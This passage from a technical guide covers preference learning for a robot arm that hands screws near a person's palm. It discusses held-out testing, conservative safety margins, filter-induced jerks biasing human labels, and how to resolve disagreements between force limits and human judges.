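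People's preferences then determine which of the permitted pick-ups the robot uses. If only a few settings can be adjusted, such as approach speed and the pause before gripping, people can tune them directly, as the user in Cosner and colleagues' study did in 120 runs. Training a reward model for the whole movement may take thousands of labels. In either case, the filter stays on and the preference score does not affect the limits.

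For the final test, the team sets aside the following from the start:

- **People** whose hands and answers played no part in training. The team splits the data by person, not by run. If the arm is safe with all of 59 new people, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of people with whom it is unsafe is just under 5 per cent.
- **Screws and hand positions** that the robot hasn't practised with.
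- **Observers** whose labels the reward model hasn't learned from.
- **A separate instrument**, such as a pressure-sensing dummy hand, so that an error in the wrist sensor can't affect both training and testing.

The team should check that the test cases are new. *Seeing Before Colliding* described its driving scenes as held out, but Tetteh and Fleming later reported that the simulator mapped every test scene back into the training pool. They also found that two sets of policies trained with the same settings differed by about 7 to 8 percentage points in their rate of catastrophic runs. The team should therefore train several policies with preferences and several without, under the same limits, and compare success, violations and people's verdicts separately. If the team then changes the policy based on the results, it needs new people for the next test.

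### When no permitted behaviour completes the task

If every pick-up breaks a limit, more training or more labels won't help. The cause may be the safety margins rather than the limit itself. Cosner and colleagues note that when engineers design each part of a system for its own worst case, the combined system can become extremely conservative. If the camera may misplace the hand by 2 centimetres and the arm may overshoot by another 2, the filter has to keep the gripper 4 centimetres away from a palm it must touch. A better camera reduces that margin without weakening the protection.

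Changing the hardware can help too. A gripper that covers the screw's tip spreads the force over more skin, so the pressure limit permits more than 25 newtons. Padding that cuts the contact stiffness to a quarter doubles the permitted speed. The person could also put the screw in a tray. If none of this works, someone responsible for safety can reconsider the limit using pain or injury data, but preference labels for quicker pick-ups do not justify raising it.

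A filter may also find no permitted command. Cosner and colleagues counted such cases as unsafe and capped the robot's speed. A robot arm near a person's hand needs a planned response for such cases. Stopping isn't always the right one, because a gripper that stops while pinching skin keeps pinching it.

### When the filter changes what people see

If a policy repeatedly commands more speed than the filter allows, the arm can jerk as the filter switches on and off. People may dislike the run because of the jerk, but the label doesn't record that the filter caused it. From such labels, a reward model could learn that approaching the hand is bad, and the policy would hesitate or stay away.

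If people judge runs recorded without the filter, they judge movements that the finished robot won't make. It is better to record with the filter on and log every command it changes, so the team can check whether runs with frequent corrections tend to get low preference scores. A smaller $\alpha$ may make the corrections gentler.

The policy should also train with the filter on. Thumm and Althoff's arm trained this way and learned to go around a person, while ContactRL's filter seems to have suppressed small corrections near the target. The two studies used different robots and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much training with the filter helps, and neither measured its effect on people's preferences.

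### When the metric and the judges disagree

| | People call the run safe | People call the run unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Within every limit** | Use it to learn preferences | A metric may be missing, or the judges may be mistaken |
| **Over a limit** | The judges may have missed the harm, or the limit may not suit the situation | Exclude it |

A run that passes every limit but looks unsafe is worth reviewing with more information. The team can show other observers the run from another camera angle, along with the report of the person whose hand the robot touched. If these observers judge the run safe, the first judgement was probably a mistake. A quick but well-controlled movement towards the hand might cause this kind of false alarm.

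If the objection persists and people make the same complaint about similar runs, a metric is probably missing. In the palm task, people might keep rejecting runs in which the screw thread drags across the skin at 4 newtons. The engineer could then try a new metric, such as force multiplied by the distance the thread slides, and test whether it predicts the judgments of people who didn't help choose it. If it does, the robot can measure scraping in every run, although someone still has to decide how much is acceptable. Until then, the team can treat any run that fails the metric or that people reject as unsafe, although this will exclude some good runs.

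When people label a run safe but the force exceeded 25 newtons, the force limit should initially override the label, because force is hard to see on video. The label may still be right if the limit ignores context, as the lane-keeping score did when a driver left the lane to pass a stopped van. In the palm example, a force spike might come from the gripper hitting its own mount after it has left the person's hand. The wrist sensor would record a violation even though nobody felt anything, and measuring force at the fingertips would fix this.
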